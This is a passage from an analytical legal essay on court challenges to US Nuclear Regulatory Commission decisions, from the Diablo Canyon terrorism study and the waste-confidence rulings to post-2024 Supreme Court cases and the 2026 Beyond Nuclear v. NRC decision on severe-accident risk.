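The new rule survived because the commission had at last written down which decisions cost could affect. Courts could enforce that limit, but the commission could still avoid an expensive change by saying that plants already provided adequate protection and then finding that the change failed the cost test. Without a definition of adequate protection, an opponent would have trouble proving that cost had influenced that first judgment. The exemption for changes needed for adequate protection still has practical effects. In 2012, a year after the accident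 at Fukushima in Japan, the commission ordered US reactor operators to prepare portable pumps and generators for disasters beyond those the plants were designed for. It found that the plants needed this equipment for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the equipment was worth the money.

### Terrorist attack at Diablo Canyon

In December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, the owner of Diablo Canyon applied for a licence to store spent fuel there in steel and concrete casks. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group that had opposed the plant since the 1970s, wanted the environmental study to cover a terrorist attack on the casks. The commission refused, giving four reasons. In June 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected all four in an opinion by Judge Sidney Thomas.

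| The commission's reason | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| An attack is too remote from the licensing decision to count as one of its effects. | The government was spending heavily to prevent exactly this kind of attack, and the commission had tightened security at nuclear sites. |
| Nobody can calculate the chance of an attack, so studying it would be meaningless. | An agency can assess a risk without putting a number on it, as the commission already did when it planned security. |
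| NEPA does not require an agency to study the worst case. | The group had asked about plausible attacks, not the worst one imaginable. |
| A public process is the wrong place to discuss security. | Secrecy may limit what an agency publishes, but it does not excuse the agency from doing the study. |

The answer on secrecy came from a 1981 Supreme Court case about naval weapons storage in Hawaii. The Court held that NEPA did not require the Navy to disclose where it kept nuclear weapons, but it treated the duty to study environmental effects as separate from the duty to publish the findings.

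The commission's best argument was about remoteness. In 1983 the Supreme Court had held that NEPA covers only effects with a reasonably close causal link to the government's action, and in other areas of law a deliberate crime by someone else often breaks such a link. Thomas's point about security spending does not fully rebut this argument, since governments also guard against things they think unlikely. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, sided with the commission in 2009 in a case about the Oyster Creek reactor. The commission has followed the 2006 ruling only for plants within the Ninth Circuit, so a plant in California gets a study of terrorism but a similar plant in New Jersey does not.

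The cask licence stayed in force, and in 2007 the commission's staff added a short study of attacks to the environmental assessment. They considered a range of plausible attacks, including one by aircraft and one by a ground force, and estimated that the nearest resident would probably receive a dose of less than 5 rem, the yearly limit for a nuclear worker. They concluded that the casks would have no significant environmental effect. They withheld most of the details, including how they had decided which attacks were plausible.

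Mothers for Peace suspected that the staff had left out the attacks most likely to set fire to the fuel's metal cladding, and complained that the staff had paid too little attention to contaminated land. The group asked for a closed hearing so that its lawyers and experts, who had handled sensitive nuclear documents before, could test the secret evidence, but the commission refused.

In February 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the commission. It held that neither NEPA nor the Atomic Energy Act entitled the group to a closed hearing. The judges examined withheld material in private and were satisfied that it supported the staff's conclusion.

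Private review by a judge guards against the worst abuse, an agency claiming evidence it does not have, but it is a poor way to find subtler mistakes. A judge who reads that the staff ruled out a certain explosive needs an expert to say whether that was sensible, and the only experts in the case who had seen the analysis worked for the commission. In *Baltimore Gas*, O'Connor had relied on the commission having published its doubts about waste, where critics could challenge them. At Diablo Canyon, the public knew little more than the conclusion and the kinds of attack the staff had considered. A closed hearing with security-cleared experts would have solved much of this problem, and the commission's refusal to hold one was lawful but hard to justify on practical grounds.

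### Waste confidence and its receding date

The commission's longest dispute over a written finding began with a promise it made about waste in 1977. NRDC had asked it to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that their waste could be disposed of safely. The commission refused, but said it would not keep licensing reactors unless it had reasonable confidence that safe disposal would come "in due course". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014), the D.C. Circuit took up the subject in 1979, when opponents challenged larger storage pools at Vermont Yankee and at Prairie Island in Minnesota. The court left the permits for the pools in place, but asked the commission whether there would be anywhere to send the fuel when the two plants' licences expired, in 2007 and 2009, and, if not, whether the fuel could safely stay at the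 plants.

In August 1984 the commission replied with what became known as the Waste Confidence Decision. It found reasonable assurance that at least one underground repository would be available by 2007–2009, and that plants could store their fuel safely for at least thirty years after their licences expired. Under the accompanying rule, the commission did not have to study that later storage each time it licensed a reactor. O'Connor had relied on this proceeding when she upheld the zero-release assumption.

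In 1990 the commission moved the expected date of the repository to the first quarter of the twenty-first century, and in 1999 it saw no need to change the date again. The Department of Energy applied in 2008 to build a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but withdrew the application in 2010 after a change of president. That December the commission dropped the date. It found reasonable assurance that a repository would be available "when necessary", and extended the period of safe storage at plants from thirty years to sixty.

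Four states, the Prairie Island Indian Community and several environmental groups went to court. Chief Judge Sentelle, writing for a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit, ruled for them in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* on 8 June 2012. He first considered whether NEPA applied. The commission argued that its finding did not authorise any reactor, and that it would study each plant when the owner applied for a licence. Sentelle replied that nobody could dispute the finding at that stage, so it in effect decided part of every licence in advance. The commission therefore had to prepare either a full environmental impact statement or a shorter assessment that justified a finding of no significant impact. It said it had done the shorter assessment.

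### The missing repository

The commission said it expected a repository because the law still required the government to pursue one, scientists knew much more than they had in the 1970s, and a more open process might win the public consent that Yucca Mountain had lacked. Sentelle shared the challengers' "considerable skepticism" about that expectation but did not rule on it. He found a simpler fault in the commission's failure to consider what would happen if no repository was built.

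His reasoning depends on the usual measure of risk, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An agency can ignore the size only if the harm is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero. The commission had found reasonable assurance of a repository. That wording, which is used in safety findings, leaves a real chance of failure, so the commission had to examine the consequences of failure. Without a repository, the fuel would apparently stay at the plants permanently.

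The commission answered that Table S-3 already covered the effects of waste, and that further study would be the kind of "abstract exercise" that the Supreme Court had declined to require in *Baltimore Gas*. Sentelle pointed out that the table was based on the assumption that a repository exists, as Bazelon had complained thirty years earlier, and so could not describe a future without one. Sentelle also thought the commission had misunderstood his question, which was about fuel left above ground at known sites for a very long time. That question was much less abstract than how a hypothetical salt repository would behave.

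*Baltimore Gas* does not conflict with this, because the Supreme Court accepted the zero-release assumption for a limited purpose while the commission examined the wider question elsewhere. By 2012 the commission had been answering that question with predictions for almost thirty years, and the predicted dates had slipped each time.

### Leaks and fires

The finding that spent fuel could stay safely at the plants for sixty years had two problems, both concerning the deep pools of water that cool the fuel. The first was that some pools had leaked into groundwater. The commission replied that the leaks had done negligible near-term harm to health, that a task force had recommended twenty-six improvements, and that inspectors would keep monitoring the pools.

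Sentelle's court rejected each of these answers. Earlier leaks might have been harmless because of the particular site or by luck, and the commission had not tried to find out. Nobody had yet tested the improvements. In citing its inspectors, the commission was in effect claiming that leaks would not happen because it was "on duty". It had extended the storage period by thirty years, so some pools might be in use for nearly a century, but its evidence was almost entirely about the past.

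If a pool lost its water, the fuel could overheat and burn. The commission had studied this danger more thoroughly and found a fire extremely unlikely, but it had not examined the consequences. The challengers argued that any probability above zero required a full impact statement. Sentelle rejected both positions. A tiny chance of a terrible fire might still be an insignificant risk, and courts would defer to the commission's judgment about that, but the commission first had to "put the weights on both sides of the scale" by considering the consequences as well as the probability.

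Suppose, for example, that the chance of a fire is one in a million each year. If the fire would cause $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1,000 a year. If it would empty a large city and cost $1 trillion, the expected damage is $1 million a year. The probability is the same in both cases, so the probability alone is not enough to determine whether the risk is significant.

Sentelle quoted the "most deferential" standard from *Baltimore Gas* and then found that the commission's analysis was not thorough enough to justify that deference. This finding is probably the most useful part of the ruling for other agencies. Judges can defer to an expert's estimate of the harm a fire would do, but the commission had made no such estimate in this assessment.

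Sentelle rejected some of the challengers' arguments. He let the commission study the pools of all plants together because many of the risks were common to them. He also refused to consider harm to property values or to the Prairie Island community's homeland, because nobody had raised those points clearly enough during the rulemaking. The requirement to raise points clearly with the agency first goes back to the Midland case.

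### The halt to final licences

Sentelle vacated the finding and the rule without discussing whether to leave them in force in the meantime. Reactors already running under valid licences were unaffected, but the commission could no longer rely on the document it had used to grant new licences and renewals. On 18 June, ten days after the ruling, 24 groups asked the commission to stop making final licensing decisions.

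On 7 August, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Project, LLC*, the five commissioners agreed to issue no licence that depended on the vacated rule until they had dealt with the court's objections. Staff reviews and hearings on other subjects would continue. The commissioners also suspended action on the new contentions about waste that opponents had filed in cases across the country, and guaranteed the public a chance to comment on whatever replaced the old finding.

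When the halt was ending in 2014, World Nuclear News' *NRC approves final rule on used fuel storage* put the number of affected licensing actions at 24:

| Type of licence | Number affected |
|---|---|
| Combined licence to build and operate a new reactor | 12 |
| Renewal of a reactor's operating licence | 8 |
| Renewal of a licence to store spent fuel | 2 |
| First operating licence | 1 |
| Early approval of a reactor site | 1 |

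Earlier counts differ slightly. The campaigners' press release, *NRC Halts Nuclear Reactor Licensing Decisions* (2012), listed at least 19 reactor decisions and omitted the storage sites. *Implementation of Commission Memorandum and Order CLI-12-16 Regarding Waste Confidence Decision* (Haney, 2012) listed 25 for the commissioners, including some applications that the staff was still expecting.

The halt caused less delay than these numbers suggest. Haney, who ran the office responsible for nuclear materials, told the commissioners that her staff could complete every step except issuing the licence. The commission published environmental studies with a paragraph explaining that a rule would settle the waste question. By August 2014 only two of the 24 actions were ready for a final decision: the licence renewals for the two Limerick reactors in Pennsylvania and for fuel storage at Calvert Cliffs.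 Plants that had applied for renewal in good time could also keep running after their old licences expired, as Indian Point 2, north of New York City, did from September 2013.

The halt therefore gives some support to judges who favour vacatur. The commission faced a real deadline, put a special team to work and finished in about two years. But the halt did little damage partly because few companies were ready to build, and vacatur would do more if many finished plants were waiting for permission to start.

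### The replacement study

The commission replaced its short assessment with a generic environmental impact statement (GEIS), a single study that settles an environmental question for many plants at once. It published a draft in September 2013, took comments for 98 days and held 13 public meetings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Approves Final Rule on Spent Fuel Storage* (2014) lists the three periods the study covered: sixty years after a reactor's licence ends, a further hundred years, and an indefinite future.

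The study answered the court's main objection by including an indefinite period, for which it assumed that no repository would ever open. It considered how this would affect land, water, air and historic sites. Separate appendices covered leaks and fires, and this time the one on fires estimated the harm as well as the probability.

The accompanying rule no longer contained a finding of reasonable assurance that a repository would be available. It stated only that the environmental effects of storage were those the study had identified. Omitting the finding made the rule easier to defend, since a court would have difficulty faulting it for a prediction it did not contain. But the commission had also dropped, at least in the regulation, an assurance it had been giving since 1977. It dropped the name "waste confidence" as well, at the request of nearly everyone who commented on the name.

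The commissioners approved the rule on 26 August 2014 by four votes to none. But the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, dissented on part of it, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. Macfarlane, a geologist, objected to the study's assumption that people would look after the fuel for ever. She also asked why the country would need a repository if leaving the fuel on the surface had such small effects.

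On the same day the commissioners ended the halt. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Calvert Cliffs 3 Nuclear Project, LLC*, they told the licensing boards to reject 22 pending contentions about storage, except where two about Indian Point raised other matters. Opponents had got the subject studied but could not contest the results at individual plants. The rule took effect on 20 October 2014, and Dillon (2014), in *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect*, reported that the commission renewed the Limerick licences that week. The halt had lasted a little over 26 months.

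### Why the court upheld it

New York, other states, the Prairie Island community and NRDC sued again. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them on 3 June 2016 in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Sentelle wrote this opinion too, joined by Edwards and Kavanaugh, who had not sat on the 2012 panel.

The challengers argued that the study should have considered the obvious alternative of no longer licensing reactors. Sentelle held that the commission could leave that question to individual licence applications, because the rule did not itself license anything. He had rejected a similar argument from the commission in 2012, when it was using the argument to avoid a proper study. This time the commission had done the study and was only postponing some questions. Its lawyers promised that it would consider alternatives and ways of reducing harm at each plant, and Sentelle took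 it "at its word". He added that opponents might be able to challenge a licence if the commission broke the promise.

NRDC complained that the commission had still not calculated the probability that no repository would open. Sentelle thought a discussion in words was enough. The commission's regulations allow this for things it cannot measure, and NRDC had not suggested a way to measure the probability. The exact figure also mattered less once the commission had described a future without a repository.

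The states' stronger objection was to how the study generalised about plants. Its estimates for fires relied on data from two sites, one in Virginia with about 300 people per square mile nearby and one close to Lake Michigan with about 860. Some plants have more people nearby than either site, and the commission admitted that an accident at one of those plants could do more harm. The study's earthquake data covered only about 70 per cent of reactor sites. Yet in 2014 the commission had described its assumptions as conservative enough to "bound" the effects, meaning pessimistic enough to cover essentially every plant.

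Sentelle conceded that the analysis was not "bounding" in the strict sense but upheld it. The commission had explained which features might make a plant more or less dangerous than the two examples, and an opponent with evidence that a plant was unusual could ask for a waiver of the rule. The commission agreed that a court could review a refusal. The ruling is more lenient than Sentelle's 2012 opinion, which mentioned pessimistic assumptions as one reason for trusting a general study. The commission had argued that the average risk to an individual does not depend on population density. That is true, but a state cannot learn from that average how many of its residents a fire might harm.

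In 2012 the commission had cited its inspections instead of analyzing future leaks. It could now also rely on those inspections, because the study had examined how leaks might occur and spread, and the requirement to monitor each site was one of several reasons to expect operators to notice a large leak.

The challengers also attacked three assumptions about the distant future. The commission assumed that plants would empty their pools within sixty years of shutting down. It could point to a regulation requiring this, the lower cost of dry casks, and experience at closed plants. It also assumed that owners would replace the casks every hundred years, which it thought was more often than necessary. These two assumptions seem reasonable.

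The assumption that institutions would guard and maintain the fuel for ever is much harder to accept. The commission acknowledged that their failure would be "catastrophic" but considered it "remote", partly because the storage sites are conspicuous and a government would be unlikely to abandon them. Sentelle called the assumption both reasonable and necessary. Yet a small yearly risk adds up over an indefinite period. If the chance of abandonment were one in a thousand each year, the chance of abandonment within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. The opponents of Table S-3 had made a similar point in 1973. Under Sentelle's own 2012 test, the commission could leave out the consequences only if the probability was effectively zero. This time it named the consequences, but it left them out of its estimate of the effects of indefinite storage by assuming that the institutions would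 last.

The ruling is easier to defend as a decision about the limits of NEPA. No study could have produced much useful information about institutions in the year 5000, and the challengers could still take their case to Congress, as Sentelle suggested.

### What the second explanations supplied

The commission's failed explanations usually went from a reassuring fact to a conclusion without showing how one led to the other. The commission reasoned that future leaks would be harmless because past leaks had been, that fires were insignificant because they were unlikely, and that there was nothing to study about an attack because nobody could calculate the odds of one. Each replacement supplied a step that a court could follow from the evidence to the conclusion, such as an estimate of what a fire would do or an account of a future without a repository. The backfit rule instead needed a legal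 distinction between the safety that the commission must require regardless of cost and the extra safety it may weigh against cost.

The D.C. Circuit could reject the commission's reliance on certain facts in one document and accept its reliance on the same facts in the next. In *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), the court explained its two New York rulings on this basis, saying that regulatory programmes could support an analysis but not replace one.

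The commission's second explanation seldom changed the result. Diablo Canyon kept its cask licence, and Limerick got its renewal. The clearest change was in the backfit rule, where the commission stopped claiming it could weigh cost against adequate protection. In the waste dispute, the commission published an account of what might happen if the government never built a repository, which none of its findings between 1984 and 2010 had included.

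## 2024 to 2026: who may sue, and how closely courts now look

Between June 2024 and June 2025, the Supreme Court decided four cases that bear on almost any challenge to a nuclear licence. *Loper Bright* and *Ohio v. EPA* made it harder for federal agencies to defend their decisions in court, while *Seven County* and *NRC v. Texas*, which involved the Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself, made it easier. In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit drew on some of this case law when it upheld the commission's finding that severe reactor accidents have a "small" environmental impact.

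### Loper Bright and technical judgment

For forty years courts had followed the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 case. If a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The fisheries agency had made the owners of herring boats pay for the federal observers on board, at up to about $710 a day, and the statute did not specify who should pay. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". Judges must now decide which reading of a statute is best. They may still give weight to an agency's reading, especially one that the agency adopted early and has kept, as Brennan did in the Fermi case.

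Roberts left deference to agencies' technical judgment largely intact. He noted that section 706 sets deferential standards for reviewing an agency's findings of fact and policy choices, but none for reviewing its reading of the law. Congress can also leave a decision to the agency, either expressly or by using a word such as "reasonable". The court then determines the limits of the agency's power and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. One of Roberts's examples was a nuclear statute that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the commission defines that term.

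The 1987 backfit ruling shows roughly which questions courts now decide without deference. A court would now decide for itself whether the commission may count cost in determining what adequate protection requires, because that is a question about the statute. But Congress left the commission to judge whether a particular pump provides adequate protection, so a court would still ask only whether the commission's answer was reasonable and reasonably explained.

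Justice Kagan, dissenting, doubted that courts could separate the two neatly. Drug law, for example, has special rules for a "protein", and somebody must decide which chains of amino acids count as one. That question is about the meaning of a word, but a chemist is better placed to answer it than a judge. Roberts replied that judges can learn from the agency's expertise while making up their own minds. This may work for a single definition, but it also gives anyone who would lose an argument about engineering a reason to present it as a dispute over what the statute means.

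### An objection left unanswered

A day before *Loper Bright*, the Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Ohio v. EPA*. The EPA had written a single plan to cut smog-forming pollution that drifted out of 23 states. It chose the controls partly by finding the point beyond which more spending would bring little improvement. Some critics of the proposal warned that the EPA would have to redo its assessment if states dropped out. Lower courts then blocked the decisions on which the plan depended in 12 of the 23 states. Those 12 states accounted for more than 70 per cent of the emissions the plan was meant to address.

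Justice Gorsuch, writing for five justices, found that the EPA had probably failed to explain why the same controls still made sense with so few states. The EPA pointed to a clause in its rule saying that the plan would continue to apply to the remaining states if some left. Gorsuch thought this clause stated a result without a reason. The Court did not consider explanations that the EPA published after the lawsuits began. It suspended the plan while the D.C. Circuit considered the case, so it decided only that the challengers were likely to win.

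Justice Barrett wrote the dissent for the four justices in the minority. She thought the critics had not made the objection specifically enough to satisfy the Clean Air Act. She also argued that the EPA had based its controls on what equipment costs across each industry, which doesn't depend on how many states take part. If she was right about the method, the EPA could have answered the objection in a few sentences, but it lost because it had not done so when it issued the rule.

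### Substantial deference for environmental studies

*Seven County* concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had published an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit found the study inadequate, partly because the board had not fully examined the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed on 29 May 2025. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, though only five joined the main opinion.

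Kavanaugh (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, held that NEPA did not require the board to study other projects, separate in time or place, that it did not regulate. Although he could have decided the case on that ground alone, he also told courts to give agencies substantial deference on how deeply and how widely to study environmental effects, so long as their choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He repeated the phrase "most deferential" from *Baltimore Gas*, where O'Connor had used it about scientific predictions, and extended the same deference to decisions about what to study.

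Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. The law firm Hogan Lovells thought the Court had fundamentally altered the review of environmental impact statements. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the Court had clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, agreed only with the result, which she said "follows inexorably from our precedent" (quoted by the law firm Fredrikson). Glicksman (2025) remarked in the subtitle of *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that deference to agencies had suddenly become a "bedrock principle". His surprise is understandable, since the Court had overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* only eleven months earlier. But the two decisions are formally consistent, because *Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of statutes, while *Seven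 County* concerned the judgments agencies make under them.

The change is probably smaller for the commission than for most agencies, since courts already deferred to it heavily under *Baltimore Gas*. Sentelle's 2012 ruling on waste would likely survive on its main point, because the commission had not considered at all what would happen without a repository and so had no study whose depth it could defend. The remedy might well be different. Kavanaugh suggested that a court need not overturn a project's approval because of a flawed study unless there is reason to think the agency would have refused the project after a better one. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, read this as support either for treating such flaws as harmless or for remand without vacatur. Under that approach, the commission might have kept issuing licences in 2012 while it wrote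 its new study.

*Seven County* does not formally apply to safety findings. Kavanaugh justified the deference largely by noting that NEPA is purely procedural, which the adequate-protection requirement is not.

### Who counts as a party

In September 2021 the commission gave Interim Storage Partners a renewable forty-year licence to store spent reactor fuel at a private site in West Texas. Texas had objected in comments on the draft environmental study but had not tried to join the licensing hearing. Fasken Land and Minerals, a company with oil and ranching interests in the region, had tried to join, but the commission had turned it away. Both asked the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, to cancel the licence, arguing that no statute allowed private storage away from a reactor.

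The Hobbs Act was an obstacle for the challengers because it lets only a "party aggrieved" challenge a licensing order. ELR's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) explains that the Fifth Circuit held that people could challenge an agency for exceeding its powers even if they were not aggrieved parties. The court then ruled that the commission had no authority to license the site.

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by reading two statutes together, with Kavanaugh writing for six justices. The Hobbs Act allows a party to sue. Under section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act, someone becomes a party to a licensing proceeding by asking for a hearing and being admitted to it. The only parties are therefore the applicant and those who have successfully intervened, and Texas and Fasken were neither. Congress has used broader language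 elsewhere, as in section 702 of the APA, which gives a right of review to a "person" whom an agency has harmed. If commenting were enough, as Texas argued, anyone could have gained the right to sue over a licence by sending in a letter.

Kavanaugh also rejected the Fifth Circuit's exception. A claim that an agency acted beyond its powers can avoid the usual limits only if the agency defied a specific prohibition in a statute and the challenger had no other way into court. Texas and Fasken had the option of intervening and then appealing.

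The Court did not decide whether the commission may license such sites, though the law firm Pillsbury thought the opinion offered "a convincing roadmap" for defending the commission's power to do so. Twelve days later, the justices told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider a similar case in light of the ruling (SCOTUSblog, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Fasken Land and Minerals, Ltd*).

Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Texas can’t go to court to block nuclear storage site, justices rule* (2025) quotes him on the risks that radioactive waste poses to Texas and its citizens. He thought both challengers were parties in the ordinary sense of the word because they had taken part in the commission's decision. Under section 189, the commission also "shall admit" any person whose interest a licence may affect. Gorsuch did not think an agency could turn such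 a person away and then use that refusal to keep them out of court. He would have held the licence unlawful.

The majority's reading does give the commission some control over who may sue it, because the commission writes the rules on which contentions are good enough and its own boards apply them. A court can review a refusal to admit someone, and Fasken took its refusal to the D.C. Circuit, where it lost in 2023. This review is a real safeguard, but it protects less than an appeal against the licence would. The court asks whether the commission reasonably applied its rules on contentions. If the contention was late or too vague, the judges never decide whether the licence was lawful.

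Even so, the majority's reading of the text is stronger than the dissent's, and Texas deserves little sympathy because it never tried to intervene. The ruling is most likely to hurt local groups with little money. If they cannot afford the expert help to get a contention admitted, they cannot contest the licence itself in court.

The limit is much looser for general rules. Courts treat people who comment on a proposed rule as parties to the rulemaking, so an environmental group can challenge a rule such as Table S-3 without first being admitted to a hearing. But a court victory against a rule may come too late to affect a licence that the commission has already granted under it. In 2025, opponents of extending the licence for Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania requested a hearing for that reason. Their "sole purpose", according to the request published by Three Mile Island Alert, was to ensure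 that any court victory over the commission's 2024 licence-renewal rule would apply to the plant.

### Why the commission called severe accidents "small"

The awaited court case was *Beyond Nuclear v. NRC*. An initial reactor licence lasts up to forty years, and each renewal can add up to twenty. According to Garcia's *Beyond Nuclear v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), 94 reactors were running in the United States at the end of 2024, and 85 of them had already had their licences renewed at least once. Many owners will therefore ask to run their plants beyond sixty years.

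The commission assesses most of the environmental effects of license renewal in a generic impact statement, which it first published in 1996 and revised in 2013 and 2024. The 2024 version covers 80 issues and settles 59 of them for all plants. One of the 59 is the risk of severe accidents, meaning those that substantially damage the reactor core and may release radioactivity. The commission rated their impact "small" because it found them extremely unlikely, although it accepted that one could do great harm. Two environmental groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, asked the D.C. Circuit to set the rating aside.

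The rating relies on a comparison with the 1996 study, in which the commission's staff used detailed accident analyses for 28 plants to predict the risk at 74. For each plant they chose a pessimistic figure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. They expressed it in person-rem per reactor per year, which is the total radiation dose to the surrounding population multiplied by the yearly chance of receiving it. The staff judged even these upper bounds to be small.

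Most owners later made their own estimates when they applied for renewal. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, for example, the upper bound was 2,995 person-rem a year and the later estimate was 69, about 44 times lower. Across all plants with both figures, the later estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the bounds.

The commission described this as a decrease of more than 10,000 per cent, and Garcia quoted the phrase in his opinion. But a risk estimate cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, and one that is 120 times lower has fallen by about 99.2 per cent. The larger percentage makes sense only as an increase, since the new estimate would have to rise by 11,900 per cent to reach the old bound. Garcia used it that way later in the opinion, where he wrote that the risk estimate would have to increase more than a hundredfold before it cast doubt on the rating.

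### What the factor of 120 leaves out

Garcia's hundredfold margin is too generous, because the factor of 120 does not include everything that the commission itself thought would raise the risk. Appendix E of the NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* treats the main additions as follows:

| Source of risk | In the factor of 120? | Effect estimated by the staff |
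|---|---|---|
| Fires, earthquakes and other external events at full power | Yes | About as large as the risk from failures inside the plant |
| Accidents at low power or during shutdown | No | Cautiously, up to two or three times the full-power risk |
| Accidents in spent fuel pools | No | Cautiously, about equal to the full-power risk |
| Higher reactor power and longer use of fuel | No | Less than 50 per cent more risk in total |

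The staff estimated the combined effect of the last three rows as a four- to fivefold increase. If the later estimates were 120 times below the 1996 bounds before that increase, they are 24 to 30 times below after it. That is a reduction of about 96 or 97 per cent, which is still a comfortable margin. The court correctly said that the reduction far outweighed the increase, but it did not combine the two when it described the remaining margin for error.

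Individual plants also vary widely around the average. The later estimate for Susquehanna in Pennsylvania is 1,055 times below its bound, while the one for Diablo Canyon is only about three times below. The middle entry in the staff's table is about 34 times below, or seven or eight times once the extra risks are included. Diablo Canyon's 1996 bound was 346 person-rem a year, and its later estimate was 101. Multiplying that estimate by four or five to account for the extra risks gives 404 to 505, which would exceed the bound.

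This would not necessarily make the risk at Diablo Canyon large. The bound for each of the two Indian Point reactors near New York City was 9,727 person-rem, and the staff had called that small too. According to the appendix, the 1996 study may have underestimated the risk at isolated plants, but the impact would still be small because the risk would remain well below the commission's health limits. But this means that the rating for some plants depends on those limits and not on the large margin that the court emphasised.

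In newer studies, the frequency of core damage from fires averages about two and a half times the figure used in the renewal applications. For earthquakes, studies covering about a third of the reactors found an average increase of 70 per cent. The staff found that neither result used up the margin, but they considered each largely on its own. However, the frequency of accidents that start inside the plant has fallen since the applications were written.

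The comparison also sets a pessimistic figure from 1996 against something closer to a best estimate today. According to the appendix, a pessimistic estimate of an accident's consequences might now be up to ten times higher than a central one. Allowing for the full factor of ten would shrink the average margin from between 24 and 30 to about two or three. A challenger could have used these numbers to make a serious argument against the rating. Garcia recorded that the environmental groups did not dispute the hundredfold figure, so the judges had little reason to examine it.

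### Ageing parts and stronger storms

The groups argued instead that the commission had left out two things that could make accidents more likely. Pipes, cables and other parts wear out, and nobody has run a commercial reactor for eighty years. Climate change may also bring worse floods and storms.

The groups had some good evidence about ageing. In 2014 the commission's own staff thought the effects of running plants beyond sixty years were serious enough to justify changing the safety regulations. A five-volume study published that October then found gaps in knowledge of how materials would behave. Curran and Leary (2025), in *Petitioners’ Initial Reply Brief*, argued on the groups' behalf that it made no sense for the commission's lawyers to dismiss these effects as speculative.

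The commission defended its accident models' assumption that parts fail at a constant rate even as they age. It refused to assume a rising rate because its safety rules exist to prevent one. It cannot renew a licence without reasonable assurance that the owner will manage the ageing of structures such as the reactor vessel. A separate regulation, the Maintenance Rule, requires owners to monitor pumps and other active equipment and correct problems. The commission also relied on the large margin in its estimates to cover anything these programmes missed.

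It gave a similar answer on climate. Floods and high winds generally contributed much less to the risk than earthquakes and fires, and the margin was large enough to cover factors the staff had not measured precisely. Existing regulations already required plants to withstand natural hazards. The commission also promised to consider significant new information about individual plants and review the whole study every ten years.

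### Support or substitute

The groups compared this with the 2012 case, in which the commission had relied on its inspectors instead of studying future leaks from spent fuel pools. Garcia, writing for a unanimous panel, thought the cases were different because this time the commission had studied severe accidents directly, including their likelihood, their consequences and the effect of failing components. It cited its safety programmes to justify one assumption in that study, that the failure rate was constant.

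The distinction is sound, but plants still rely mainly on the programmes to manage ageing. If the programmes fail, the assumption no longer holds, and the study does not estimate how much worse things would then be. The commission's position is reasonable mainly because parts would have to become far less reliable before the average plant reached the old bound. Garcia also noted that the groups had offered no concrete reason to think the programmes were ineffective. He read the 2014 documents as the start of several years of research, after which the commission had updated its guidance on ageing. The commission had less to point to in 2012.

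Beyond Nuclear (2025) had told the court that *Seven County* should not apply. It argued that the railway case was about indirect effects of projects that the board did not control, whereas the commission regulates ageing equipment directly and would itself cause the added risk by renewing the licences. Garcia answered that ageing and climate were possible causes of accidents, and that NEPA required the commission to study the environmental harm from accidents, which it had done. How closely to examine each cause was a question of depth, on which *Seven County* requires courts to defer to the agency.

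An agency could misuse this reasoning, since it can describe nearly anything it leaves out as an input to something it studied. The 2012 case suggests a limit, because there the commission had estimated the chance of a fuel fire but not the damage. Here it had estimated both likelihood and damage, and the groups wanted one of those estimates to be more precise. They would have had a stronger case with even a rough estimate of how much ageing or storms might add. Garcia pointed out that nobody had offered one for storms, or even speculated that climate change could use up much of the margin.

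Curran and Leary's best argument concerned the contemporaneous-reasons rule. They said the impact statement's only reason for refusing to consider the two subjects was that they were "outside the scope" of the review. On their account, the commission's lawyers had abandoned that reason in court and invented others that contradicted each other. In one place the lawyers said the effects were too uncertain to study, and in another that the commission had studied them.

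Garcia thought this was unfair to the commission, and the record mostly supports him. In its published response to the comments on climate, the commission had mentioned the large margin and said it could cover "imperfectly quantified factors". Curran and Leary quoted that passage in a footnote, complaining that it did not mention climate change. The passage is vague, and the court had to read it with the rest of the document to find a full explanation. Still, the commission had published the main reason before anyone sued, which the EPA had failed to do in *Ohio v. EPA*.

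The groups also objected that owners who had already studied ways to make severe accidents less likely or less harmful would not have to study them again. The court rejected this for the same reasons it rejected their other objections. The groups had until 19 October 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, or longer if they first sought a rehearing or obtained an extension.

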